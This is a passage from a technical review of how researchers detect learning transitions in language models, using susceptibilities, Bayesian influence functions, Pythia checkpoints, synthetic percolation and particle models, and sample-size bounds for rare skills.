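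This matters most early in training. He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganised mainly between steps 512 and 1,600, a range with only one public checkpoint. They fitted a single set of features to 32 checkpoints together, so they could follow each feature as it grew or decayed. Researchers could similarly cluster tokens on their susceptibilities from several checkpoints at once.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. According to *Patterning*, computing the susceptibilities for one map of the small transformer takes about 40 million forward passes, nearly three times as many as training the model. Maps for 29 checkpoints would therefore take about 77 times as many as training. A method that needs less computation would take up to 100 tokens from each final cluster and follow only those. For Pythia-14M, this would reduce the number of tokens at each checkpoint from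 780,000 to at most 51,000. It could show when the final clusters became distinct, but finding temporary groups would still require clustering some intermediate checkpoints separately.

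## Influence between token classes, and why some tokens cannot show a transition

Susceptibilities compare tokens indirectly, through the heads that respond to them. A researcher can also compare two tokens directly by checking whether weight changes that raise the loss on one also raise it on the other. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues track this relationship through training. They derive how much a transition should affect each pair of tokens, and for some pairs the main effect is zero.

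### The Bayesian influence function

Influence measures how a model's loss on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. The classical calculation assumes training has reached a single best setting of the weights, and it requires the inverse of the Hessian. This inverse doesn't exist when some weight changes leave the loss unchanged, as they do in neural networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by averaging over the local posterior.

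The derivation follows the same steps as for susceptibilities. Giving example *i* extra weight ε multiplies the density at each weight setting by $e^{-\varepsilon\ell_i(w)}$. The average loss on example *j* then changes at the rate

$$\text{BIF}(i,j)=\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\ell_j]\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

This is the Bayesian influence function. An inverse temperature other than 1 multiplies every value by the same constant. The influence is helpful if it is negative, meaning that more weight on *i* lowers the loss on *j*, and harmful if it is positive. If three perturbed models have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on *i*, and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on *j*, the covariance is 0.013 and the influence is −0.013.

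The examples can be single tokens, and one SGLD run gives the influence between every pair. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between numbers and their spellings, such as "3" and "three". For such comparisons, they divide the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation between −1 and 1, so that tokens with highly variable losses don't dominate.

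The probe tokens don't have to come from text the model has seen. For a new example, influence measures the effect of introducing it rather than of giving it more weight. As with susceptibilities, different probe sets can share the same SGLD samples.

### Influence within and between phases

Suppose the local posterior covers two separate regions of weight space, called phases *U* and *V*. For example, models in *V* can complete repeated pairs and models in *U* can't. The phases have probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, which add up to 1. During a transition, probability moves from *U* to *V*.

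Let $\mu_{iU}$ be the average loss on token *i* in phase *U*, and $\text{Cov}_U$ the covariance of the two losses within that phase. The average product of the losses is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_j]=\pi_U\left(\text{Cov}_U+\mu_{iU}\mu_{jU}\right)+\pi_V\left(\text{Cov}_V+\mu_{iV}\mu_{jV}\right)$$

Subtracting the product of the two overall averages leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\pi_U\text{Cov}_U+\pi_V\text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{iU}-\mu_{iV})(\mu_{jU}-\mu_{jV})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

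The influence is minus this sum. The between-phase part exists because a move from one phase to the other changes both losses. If the phases have equal shares and the losses differ by 0.5 and 0.4 nats, it comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05. The table shows how it changes as probability moves between the phases:

| Share of phase *U* | Differences 0.5 and 0.4 | Differences 0.5 and −0.4 | Differences 0.5 and 0 |
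|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0 |

The between-phase part is largest when the phases have equal shares, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. Influence can also change sign if the between-phase part is larger in magnitude than the covariance within the phases. But if either token has the same average loss in both phases, the between-phase part is zero throughout the transition. The between-phase part can therefore reveal a transition only on tokens that the two phases predict differently.

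In the earlier example, a model learns to copy and raises its probability for the second token of a repeated pair from 1/16 to 1/2. The loss on these tokens falls by 2.08 nats between the phases, so the between-phase covariance of two such tokens reaches 0.25 × 2.08² = 1.08. This covariance stays at zero for headlines in which nothing repeats.

Averaging over a broad class weakens the between-phase covariance more than it weakens a drop in loss. If only a tenth of the tokens in a class complete repeated pairs, the average difference in loss is a tenth as large. The average between-phase covariance is a hundredth as large, about 0.011, because it multiplies two differences.

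#### Changes within phases

A token with the same average loss in both phases may still show the transition through the within-phase part of the covariance. For example, the model might predict the token equally well in the new phase but use different weights to do so. The covariance could then move from 0.01 to 0.03, or to −0.01, which would appear as a step or a sign change instead of a peak.

Normalising can also make a token show a change when its own loss hasn't changed. Suppose that within each phase, two tokens' losses each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the phases differ by 0.4 on the first token and agree on the second, the correlation falls to 0.22 when the phases have equal shares, because the first token's loss has become more variable. The second token would then show a temporary dip.

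In theory, if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested this in *The Loss Kernel* on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with different input symbols for each. Across 10,000 problems, covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. They did not establish that the model uses separate weights for the two tasks, but the result suggests that a probe set containing only additions could miss a transition in division entirely.

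#### Gradient training and the two-phase model

The two-phase model is an idealisation, since gradient training produces one setting of the weights at a time, not a distribution across two phases. An SGLD chain that starts from a checkpoint in one phase may never reach the other, especially if γ holds it close to the start. Proofs that SGLD eventually covers the whole distribution usually assume a limit on how quickly the gradient can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed the standard limits.

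Transitions in the posterior and in training don't have to match either. In a toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues saw the posterior shift from a pentagonal arrangement of weights to a hexagonal one between 600 and 700 training examples, but they never saw gradient training make the same shift. They conjecture that each transition in training does have a counterpart in the posterior. Lee and colleagues regard this link as the main gap in their theory.

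### A network that learns a hierarchy

To test the predictions, Lee and colleagues began with a two-layer linear network whose learning they could calculate. It learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The features form a tree that separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The network learns the broadest distinctions first, and the strength of each one grows as

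$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0}$$

where *s* is its final strength, $g_0$ its initial strength and τ a time constant. If each branch of the tree has one feature, the final strengths for the three levels are √7, √3 and 1. Starting from 0.001, they reach half their final values at about 1.5τ, 2.2τ and 3.5τ.

The loss on object *i* is a sum over the distinctions *k*:

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\varepsilon_{ik}^2\,(s_k-g_k)^2$$

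Here $\varepsilon_{ik}$ measures how much distinction *k* concerns object *i*. It is zero for the sparrow when *k* separates dogs from cats, so the sparrow's loss can't show when the network learns that distinction. The sparrow's loss falls at about the same time only because the network is also learning to tell the sparrow from the other bird.

The influence of one object on another changed as the network learned finer distinctions in the tree. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, extra weight on the dog improved performance on the sparrow and worsened it on the pine. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on the dog worsened performance on the sparrow. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the objects branched apart.

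The researchers checked these curves by retraining. When they left the dog out, the changes in loss on the other objects followed a course similar to the influence. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. The effect on the cat was largest around pass 6,000, when the influence peaked, while the critical period for the sparrow came earlier. The match with full retraining is close partly because the published curve uses the SGLD settings that agreed best with it. However, a direct calculation without sampling gave similar peaks and sign changes.

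These results show that influence can change sharply at a transition, but they don't confirm the between-phase formula. Learning to separate mammals from birds lowers the loss on both the dog and the sparrow, so the formula predicts a helpful influence between them, but the influence in the network was harmful. More likely, the network still treats all animals alike at this point, so a weight change that gives them all more mammal features lowers the loss on the dog and raises it on the sparrow. This happens close to a single checkpoint, so it belongs to the within-phase part.

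### Token classes in Pythia

For real text, Lee and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia-14M and 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile. They sorted tokens into six overlapping classes: word parts, word ends, formatting, induction patterns, and left and right delimiters, such as opening and closing brackets. For each pair of classes, they averaged the normalised influence over all pairs with one token from each class, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

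As a check, they predicted each token's class from the classes of the 30 tokens with the strongest helpful influence on it. By the end of training, these predictions were better than chance for every class. They chose the SGLD settings for the published curves based on how well the predictions worked, but report that other settings gave similar curves.

#### Induction patterns

The influence among induction tokens began to bend at about step 128. It became more helpful over the next 30,000 steps, then weakened. Lee and colleagues interpret the bend as the start of induction and cite earlier work on Pythia in support.

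That earlier work gives a later date than step 128, which corresponds to only 0.27 billion tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads in most Pythia models emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 950. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention to the preceding token, which the induction circuit needs, in 36 Pythia runs, nine of them with the 14-million-parameter model. This attention typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000.

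The bend at step 128 is therefore unlikely to reflect a working induction circuit. The model may instead have been learning common word pairs. The published definition of the class covers any pair that has already appeared in the text, which would include "of the", whereas *Embryology of a Language Model* counts only uncommon pairs. Recomputing the curve with only uncommon pairs would test this explanation.

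The model may have kept the skill despite the weakening after step 30,000. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues saw individual heads stop performing a function while others took it over, and performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

#### Brackets

Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training but soon began to harm each other. This is consistent with the model first learning that brackets of any kind are likely in some contexts, then learning to tell opening brackets from closing ones.

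Splitting the two classes by type of bracket gave a different result. Later in training, opening and closing brackets of the same type had a helpful influence on each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. The broad classes mix these matching pairs with pairs such as "{" and "]", so the helpful influence does not show in their average.

Sign changes also matter for methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's contributions over all of training. A token that helps early and harms later could have a total near zero, even if both effects were strong.

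### A synthetic probe for induction

The public Pythia checkpoints are widely spaced, so Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. Their probe set was repeated random sequences, as in the standard induction test. No two sequences shared any tokens, so their second halves had only the repetition in common. They drew the perturbed weights using the Pile and only recorded losses on the synthetic text.

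The correlation between losses on repeated tokens from different sequences suddenly rose sharply, then peaked and levelled off. The induction scores of the relevant heads had begun to rise just before. Loss correlations stayed low among first-half tokens and between first-half and second-half tokens.

This is the clearest example of how the choice of tokens determines whether a transition is visible. The sequences, checkpoints and perturbed weights are the same for all the tokens. Learning induction doesn't help the model predict tokens in the random first halves, so the between-phase part for those tokens should be close to zero. Confirming that the rise comes from matching pairs would require a shuffled control, as with the loss on repeated sequences.

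### Extra weight at different times

If influence shows when a model is ready to learn from certain tokens, giving those tokens extra weight should have different effects at different points in training. Lee and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps on the Pile. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. These runs and a control run without the extra weight had the same initialization and data order.

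In the control run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. (Step numbers can't be compared directly with Pythia's, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends on batch and context size.) The influence among induction tokens became more helpful slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that. The effect of the extra weight followed this pattern:

- In the earliest windows, it delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming.
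- Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed.
- In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction score rose rapidly, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

The model's state when the extra weight was applied is a more plausible cause of this than differences in the supply of useful text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that the training examples with the most influence on Pythia-14M's induction heads were highly repetitive and spread evenly through training.

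The harm from early weighting is harder to reconcile with *Patterning*, in which induction heads formed earlier when induction patterns had extra weight throughout training, including the first steps. In that paper, the benefit of later weighting may have outweighed the early harm, or the harm may have come from removing the extra weight after 500 steps. The harm could also be specific to one random seed, since only one run is described for each window. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, and with the same extra weight on unrelated tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

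## Two physics models in which the choice of measurement changes what appears

In real text, nobody knows exactly which tokens depend on a skill, so a flat curve could mean that the model hasn't changed or that the researcher measured the wrong tokens. These explanations are easier to tell apart with simulated physical data, because the rules behind it are known. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities in two transformers trained on such data, one on random grids and the other on colliding particles.

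### Grids with a path from bottom to top

The first model's data consists of 16-by-16 grids in which each site is either occupied or empty. A grid percolates if a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from the bottom row to the top. The researchers fill each site with probability *h*, the occupation rate, and keep the grid only if it percolates. The rates in the training data are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.6.

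The model has 15 million parameters and is autoregressive, so it predicts each site from the ones before it, as a language model predicts tokens. It reads the rows from bottom to top and each row from left to right, and also receives *h* as an input. Every training step used new grids, so memorisation can't explain its progress.

Most sites don't affect whether the grid percolates, and the model only has to predict that they are occupied with probability *h*. A critical site is one that must be occupied, given the sites before it, for the grid to percolate. Suppose the bottom row of a 3-by-3 grid is occupied, empty, empty. The path can only continue through the first site of the second row, so that site is critical. Once it is occupied, the site to its right isn't critical, because the path can go straight up.

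To check a site in a finished grid, a researcher empties it, leaves the earlier sites alone and fills all the later ones. If the grid no longer percolates, the site is critical. (The paper's appendix gives this last condition the wrong way round.)

An ideal model assigns probability 1 to a critical site being occupied. A model that had learned to use *h* but had learned nothing about percolation would have a loss of −log *h* there, which is 1.05 nats at *h* = 0.35 and 0.51 nats at *h* = 0.6.

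### Two susceptibilities to the occupation rate

The susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues describe the response to mixing in other text. Here the shift is a small change in *h*, and the estimate is

$$\chi(h)=-\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\operatorname{Cov}_w\left(L^h(w),\ \operatorname{Cov}_x\left(K(x),\ell(x,w)\right)\right)$$

where *K* is the number of occupied sites in grid *x*, ℓ is the model's loss on that grid, and $L^h$ is its average loss on grids with rate *h*. The inner covariance is over grids. It is positive when a perturbed model does worse on fuller grids than on emptier ones. The outer covariance is over weights sampled from the local posterior. A positive susceptibility means that raising the occupation rate would raise the expected loss.

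A masked susceptibility counts only chosen sites. For the critical-site version, Hitchcock and colleagues included only the losses at critical sites in ℓ, while *K* and $L^h$ still covered the whole grid. The two versions behaved very differently:

| | All sites | Critical sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Rates below about 0.475 | Negative | Positive |
| Rates above about 0.475 | Positive | Positive |
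| Across rates | Roughly symmetric around 0.475 | Highest at low rates |
| During training | Decays to zero | Appears to decay to zero |

The sign change in the first column is between occupation rates at the same checkpoint, so it isn't a transition in training. It occurs at the middle of the range of rates used in training. Early in training, the model's loss is lowest on grids near the average rate and rises as the rate moves away in either direction. Later, the model becomes calibrated to the whole range and the susceptibility fades. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute this pattern to the mixture of rates, not to percolation.

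They interpret the second column as a sign that percolation is easier to learn from sparser grids. A simple reason may be that, in the losses calculated above, ignoring percolation adds about twice as much loss per critical site at the lowest rate as at the highest.

Because covariances add, the susceptibility over all sites is the sum of a part from critical sites and a part from the others. At low rates, the other sites must contribute a negative amount that outweighs the positive amount from critical sites. For example, if critical sites contributed +0.1 and the rest −0.5, the total would be −0.4. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that sparse grids were a poor fit for the model and might leave them out of the training data, although they are the most useful for learning percolation.

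### Retraining and simpler measures

To test the second interpretation, Hitchcock and colleagues retrained the model with rates drawn in proportion to $e^{\alpha h}$, so that a negative α favours sparse grids and a positive α dense ones. They removed the top eight rows from 16,384 grids, had each model fill them in, and measured the height of the tallest cluster. A model that always completed a path would score 16. Every model was tested on grids from the same even spread of rates, so none had the advantage of being tested on its own training mixture.

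The models trained on sparser grids learned percolation faster, and those trained on denser grids learned it more slowly. This is good evidence for the prediction because the score doesn't depend on SGLD or the local posterior. *Patterning* had used retraining to test susceptibilities in a language model, but without an exact rule for which tokens required the skill.

Three simpler measures did not predict the result as cleanly:

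- The loss on grids with a given rate did not rise or fall consistently with the rate.
- The size of that loss's gradient was noisy, and the order of the rates kept changing.
- The dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the loss at critical sites put the rates in a consistent order. But it changed sign twice while the model was learning percolation, and its curves were less clearly separated.

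The first two measures use all sites, while the third, which came closest, uses critical sites. Much of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the right sites rather than from using a susceptibility. The obvious further comparison is with the plain average loss at critical sites for each rate, which takes much less compute. Hitchcock and colleagues leave a more detailed comparison to future work.

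The data has its own transition. On an infinite grid, percolation becomes possible only once the occupation rate reaches about 0.593, which is within the training range. The susceptibilities had no unusual feature near this rate, probably because the grids are too small for the transition to be sharp.

### Tilting the data by a function

The grids have a natural setting to adjust, but most data doesn't. For such cases, Hitchcock and colleagues propose choosing a function ψ that gives every example a number, then favouring examples with high values:

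$$q_h(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)}$$

This is called exponential tilting. At *h* = 0 the data is unchanged, and a negative *h* gives more weight to examples with low ψ. Suppose three equally common kinds of example have ψ values of 0, 1 and 2. With *h* = 0.5, their weights are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so their shares become 19%, 31% and 51%, and the average of ψ rises from 1 to 1.32. Changing the occupation rate of the grids is also a tilt, with ψ equal to the number of occupied sites.

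For a small *h*, the share of each example changes in proportion to how far its ψ is above or below the average. The average loss therefore changes at the rate $\operatorname{Cov}_x(\psi,\ell)$, and the susceptibility of an observable φ is

$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}_w\left(\phi(w),\ \operatorname{Cov}_x\left(\psi(x),\ell(x,w)\right)\right)$$

The researcher can estimate the inner covariance from an ordinary sample of the training distribution. Unlike mixture-based susceptibilities, the inner covariance requires no second dataset, which helps when a dataset that isolates the property of interest is hard to collect.

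### Colliding particles

The second model predicts how 64 identical particles will move in a two-dimensional box under gravity. When two particles overlap, they push each other apart like a damped spring. The model is a transformer with about 433,000 parameters. Only its attention heads can pass information between particles, so it should need them to predict collisions.

Hitchcock and colleagues tilted the data by the total collision force, the sum of the forces between all pairs of particles. They then computed two susceptibilities, one with the sampler changing only the attention heads' weights and one with it changing all the weights.

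The heads-only susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning more collisions would have raised the expected loss. It then quickly became negative while the error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The whole-model susceptibility stayed flat, with no clear sign change.

Both versions used the same training distribution and the same function ψ, so the probe data can't explain why one of them didn't show the transition. They differed in which weights the sampler changed. One possible reason this matters is that most random changes to the whole model affect its loss in ways unrelated to collisions, such as by disturbing how it predicts a single particle's motion. These effects could hide the smaller contribution from the heads. A researcher who finds no transition should try restricting the measurement to individual components before replacing the probe set.

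The experiment doesn't establish that the signal is specific to attention heads. Repeating it with only the weights of the other layers would test this. The function ψ is also broader than its name suggests, because particles resting on one another in a pile exert forces too. The transition was already visible in a simpler measure, the error on colliding particles, so in this case the susceptibility confirmed it.

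### Trying many functions

Hitchcock and colleagues recommend trying several functions instead of searching for the best one in advance. For the particles, the average overlap or the number of contacts could have replaced the total force. Extra functions add little computation because most of it goes into sampling weights. In the percolation experiment, each chain ran for 10,240 steps, and only the last 512 contributed to the estimate. Each added function reuses the existing samples and losses, and requires only another covariance between those losses and the new values of ψ.

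With per-token susceptibilities, even less work is needed. Elliott and Murfet show that a susceptibility is linear in the change to the data. The response to any tilt is therefore a weighted average of the values for single examples:

$$\chi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\psi(x)-\bar\psi\right)\chi_x\right]$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the average of ψ and $\chi_x$ is the susceptibility for example *x*. Suppose three examples have susceptibilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. A function with values 0, 1 and 2 gives (−0.2 + 0 − 0.2)/3 = −0.13. A function with values 1, 0 and 1 gives zero, because the first and last examples cancel. The second function would miss the response entirely, even though the samples and the examples are the same.

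Trying hundreds of functions would also produce some sign changes by chance. Shuffling the values of ψ among the examples and recomputing the curve would show how often this happens, again without new sampling.

### Applying the method to text

For text, ψ could be the number of repeated token pairs, the depth of nested brackets or a rating from another model. Developers already tilt text this way to select training data. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rate documents for qualities such as educational value, then sampled them in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where *s* is the rating. This is a tilt with *h* = 1/τ. At τ = 2, a document rated two points higher is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at each draw. *CuraWeb* (2026) selects from 6.4 billion documents and instead raises the score to a power, which separates the highest scores more sharply.

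Rating the text in a probe set takes little compute. Wettig and colleagues needed 520 H100 GPU-hours to rate 260 billion tokens. At that speed, one GPU would rate 2 million tokens in about 15 seconds.

A harder problem is that properties of text tend to occur together. *Patterning in Practice* computed susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of responses and used them to reweight the training data of a reward model. The resulting weights correlated at −0.075 with the use of numbered lists, but this shrank to −0.006 among pairs of similar length. The paper concludes that the apparent effect of formatting mostly came from length. A function that counts list items could mislead a researcher in the same way, so it would be sensible to compare texts of similar length or remove the part of ψ that length predicts.

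Text also has few equivalents of critical sites. Nested brackets come close, since the most recent unclosed bracket determines which closing bracket is correct. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia-1B on strings of four bracket types at all 154 public checkpoints, and scored only the positions where a closing bracket comes next. At most of these positions, another opening bracket would also be allowed. The final model was right 59.5% of the time, and 77% of its errors were opening brackets. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions. The 86% figure is a better measure of whether the model has learned to match brackets.

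Ji and colleagues also computed, for each of the model's 144 components, how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in that component's weights. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in this sensitivity tended to accompany changes in how much the component mattered to the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so a change in the curve measured for one component may not be specific to that component.

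### Sampling settings

The main limitations Hitchcock and colleagues give are that they studied only two synthetic systems and did not systematically test how the sampling settings affect the results. Few combinations of step size, *nβ* and γ are usable. The researchers chose settings for which the loss levelled off and separate chains agreed, and used the same settings at every checkpoint of a model. These criteria don't involve the susceptibility, which reduces the risk of tuning the settings until the expected curve appears.

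Large language models may be harder to sample. Ji and colleagues report that, with the usual pull towards the checkpoint, SGLD at the scale of Pythia-1B moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this determines the samples almost entirely. They therefore limited their samples to weight changes that preserve the predictions. A similar check on the particle model's checkpoints after the sign change would show whether the sampled networks could still predict collisions.

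## Can a finite probe set rule out unobserved transitions?

Without an exact rule like the one for critical sites, a researcher whose curves stay flat has to decide how much the flatness proves. There are three claims to choose from:

| Claim | Can a finite probe set support it? |
|---|---|
| No transition appeared on this probe set | Yes, because it only describes the measurements |
| No transition above a stated size occurred in any skill above a stated frequency | Sometimes, if the sample is large enough and ordinary progress is predictable enough |
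| No transition occurred | No |

The claim with a stated size and frequency, or bounded claim, is the most useful one that a probe set can support.

### Rare skills in an average loss

Suppose a skill matters for 1 token in 1,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats. To judge whether such a small fall is real, a researcher compares it with the standard error, the typical error that comes from measuring only a sample of tokens. If the change in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of σ across tokens, the standard error for *n* independent tokens is σ/√*n*. For a skill with frequency *p* and a drop of Δ, the fall equals *z* standard errors when

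$$n=\left(\frac{z\sigma}{p\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ = 0.5 and *z* = 3, this is (1.5/0.002)² = 562,500 tokens. Even then, sampling error would put the measured fall below three standard errors half the time. A 95% chance of exceeding that threshold takes 2.4 times as many tokens:

| Frequency of the skill | Tokens for an expected fall of three standard errors | Tokens for a 95% chance of detection |
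|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 56 | 135 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,625 | 13,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 562,500 | 1.35 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56 million | 135 million |

A targeted probe set, in which every token requires the skill, needs only a few tokens. Even if the changes on those tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the expected fall would be three standard errors with nine tokens.

The calculation assumes that the researcher scores both checkpoints on the same tokens. The loss varies much more between tokens than the change in loss does. If the standard deviation of the loss were 3 nats and the researcher scored each checkpoint on different text, the requirement would rise from 562,500 to about 40 million tokens per checkpoint.

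It also assumes independent tokens, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tokens from each document and ρ is the correlation between the changes on any two of them. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11, and the requirement becomes 6.2 million tokens. Chang and colleagues took ten tokens from each sequence, which would reduce the factor to 1.09 at the same correlation.

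Ordinary improvement is a harder problem because more text doesn't remove it. In Dahiya and Blondin's measurements, Pythia-160M's loss on the Pile fell by an average of 0.12 nats per 1,000 steps between steps 1,000 and 10,000, nearly 60 times the 0.002-nat drop in the example. If a researcher can predict the ordinary trend only to within 0.01 nats, a skill used on 1 token in 1,000 would have to lower the loss on those tokens by more than 10 nats to stand out, however large the sample. That is close to the entire loss of an untrained model. Many small drops at different times can also add up to a smooth curve.

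### Including at least one example

A researcher who examines tokens individually, instead of averaging them, needs far less text. The chance that *n* independent tokens include no example of a skill with frequency *p* is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If a skill is used on 1 token in 1,000, a probe set needs about 3,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for finding a rare input that triggers unsafe behaviour.

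Conversely, the bound implies that if a researcher can recognise a skill and finds no example of it in 3,000 tokens, the skill probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens.

Covering many skills at once takes only somewhat more text than covering one. A sample of ln(20*K*)/*p* tokens is enough for a 95% chance of including every one of *K* skills, if each has a frequency of at least *p*. For 1,000 skills and a frequency of 1 in 1,000, that is about 9,900 tokens.

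But including a skill is easier than recognising its transition. A single token's loss can jump for many reasons, so researchers look for groups of tokens that change together. Gordon and colleagues' clustering method needs groups of at least 20 tokens. To have a 95% chance of containing 20 examples, a probe set needs about 28/*p* tokens, or 28,000 in this case, and the method must still separate those examples from the other tokens.

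Skills that occur in bursts need even more text. Suppose only 1 document in 10,000 contains chess notation, but half the tokens in that document depend on it. The overall frequency is 1 in 20,000 tokens, which suggests a sample of 60,000 tokens. But if these came from 60 whole documents, the chance of including any chess would be only 0.6%. The bound should be applied to the number of documents, which means sampling about 30,000 of them.

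### Good–Turing estimation

These calculations need a frequency for each skill, which nobody knows for skills that nobody has noticed. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids this by estimating the total frequency of everything missing from a sample. This total is the unseen mass, the probability that the next item will belong to a category not yet in the sample. The estimate is

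$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. If 400 of the words in a 10,000-word sample appear only once, the chance that the next word is new is about 4%.

This works because removing an item from the sample leaves its category missing from the rest only if that item was the sole example. The share of such items therefore estimates how often an item's category is new to a sample one item smaller. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) state in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the expected estimate from *n* items exactly equals the expected unseen mass after *n* − 1.

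The estimate has a known margin of error, which doesn't depend on the distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this result to study facts that appear once in training data. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points with 10,000 items and 0.5 points with 1 million. So even if no category appeared exactly once in a sample of 1 million items, the guarantee would still allow unseen categories to make up 0.5% of the text. These could include five skills, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, although such skills would almost certainly appear in a sample of that size.

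The guarantee concerns the absolute error, but for rare skills the relative error matters more. An estimate of 0.01% is of little use if the truth could be 0.5%. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every possible distribution. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples, but the unseen mass of one is 1.4 times that of the other. Good–Turing achieves a small relative error when frequencies follow a power law with many rare categories. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law, and Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies do too, but nobody has been able to count skills to check.

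#### Counting skills

Good–Turing estimation requires a rule for deciding whether two items belong to the same category. Ecologists can classify animals by species, and software testers can classify inputs just as clearly by recording the path each one takes through a program. *STADS* (2018) treats these paths as species and uses the chance of discovering a new one as a measure of the remaining risk. After 100 hours of one testing campaign, a simple version of this measure put the chance at about 2 in 100 million per input.

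No comparable list exists for skills. Closing a bracket could count as one skill, or closing round and square brackets could count as two. The estimated unseen mass is nearly 100% if each token in its full context counts as a separate skill, because almost every item in the sample is then unique, and zero if all text counts as one skill. A single token can also depend on several skills. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that a test input can likewise belong to several species.

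The effect of finer categories also appears in other kinds of data. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then split these by the sensor's tilt to get 44 categories, and by the intensity of movement to get 78. The share of recordings in categories with too few examples rose with each split. The true shares could be higher, because they calculated them from observed frequencies, which count categories that never appeared as zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in text, where grouping by wording keeps paraphrases apart and so inflates the estimate of what is missing.

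Automatic clusters don't provide the missing list. Gordon and colleagues set a minimum cluster size, so no cluster can appear exactly once, and Good–Turing would estimate the unseen mass as zero. Yet more than a third of their tokens belong to no cluster.

### Uses outside the pretraining mixture

Frequencies and unseen mass both describe the distribution the sample came from. If the probe set comes from the pretraining mixture, they don't measure how often a skill matters elsewhere. For example, the standard induction test uses strings of random tokens repeated twice. These strings are practically absent from the Pile, so even a very large sample from it would contain none, yet the loss on them falls sharply when induction heads form.

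Srivastava describes the same problem for safety tests. A test set may contain very little abusive language, while some users write almost nothing else. Let ε be the probability of a triggering input in the tests and δ its probability in use. If *L* is the difference in average loss between triggering and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any way of estimating the risk from *m* random tests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

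$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

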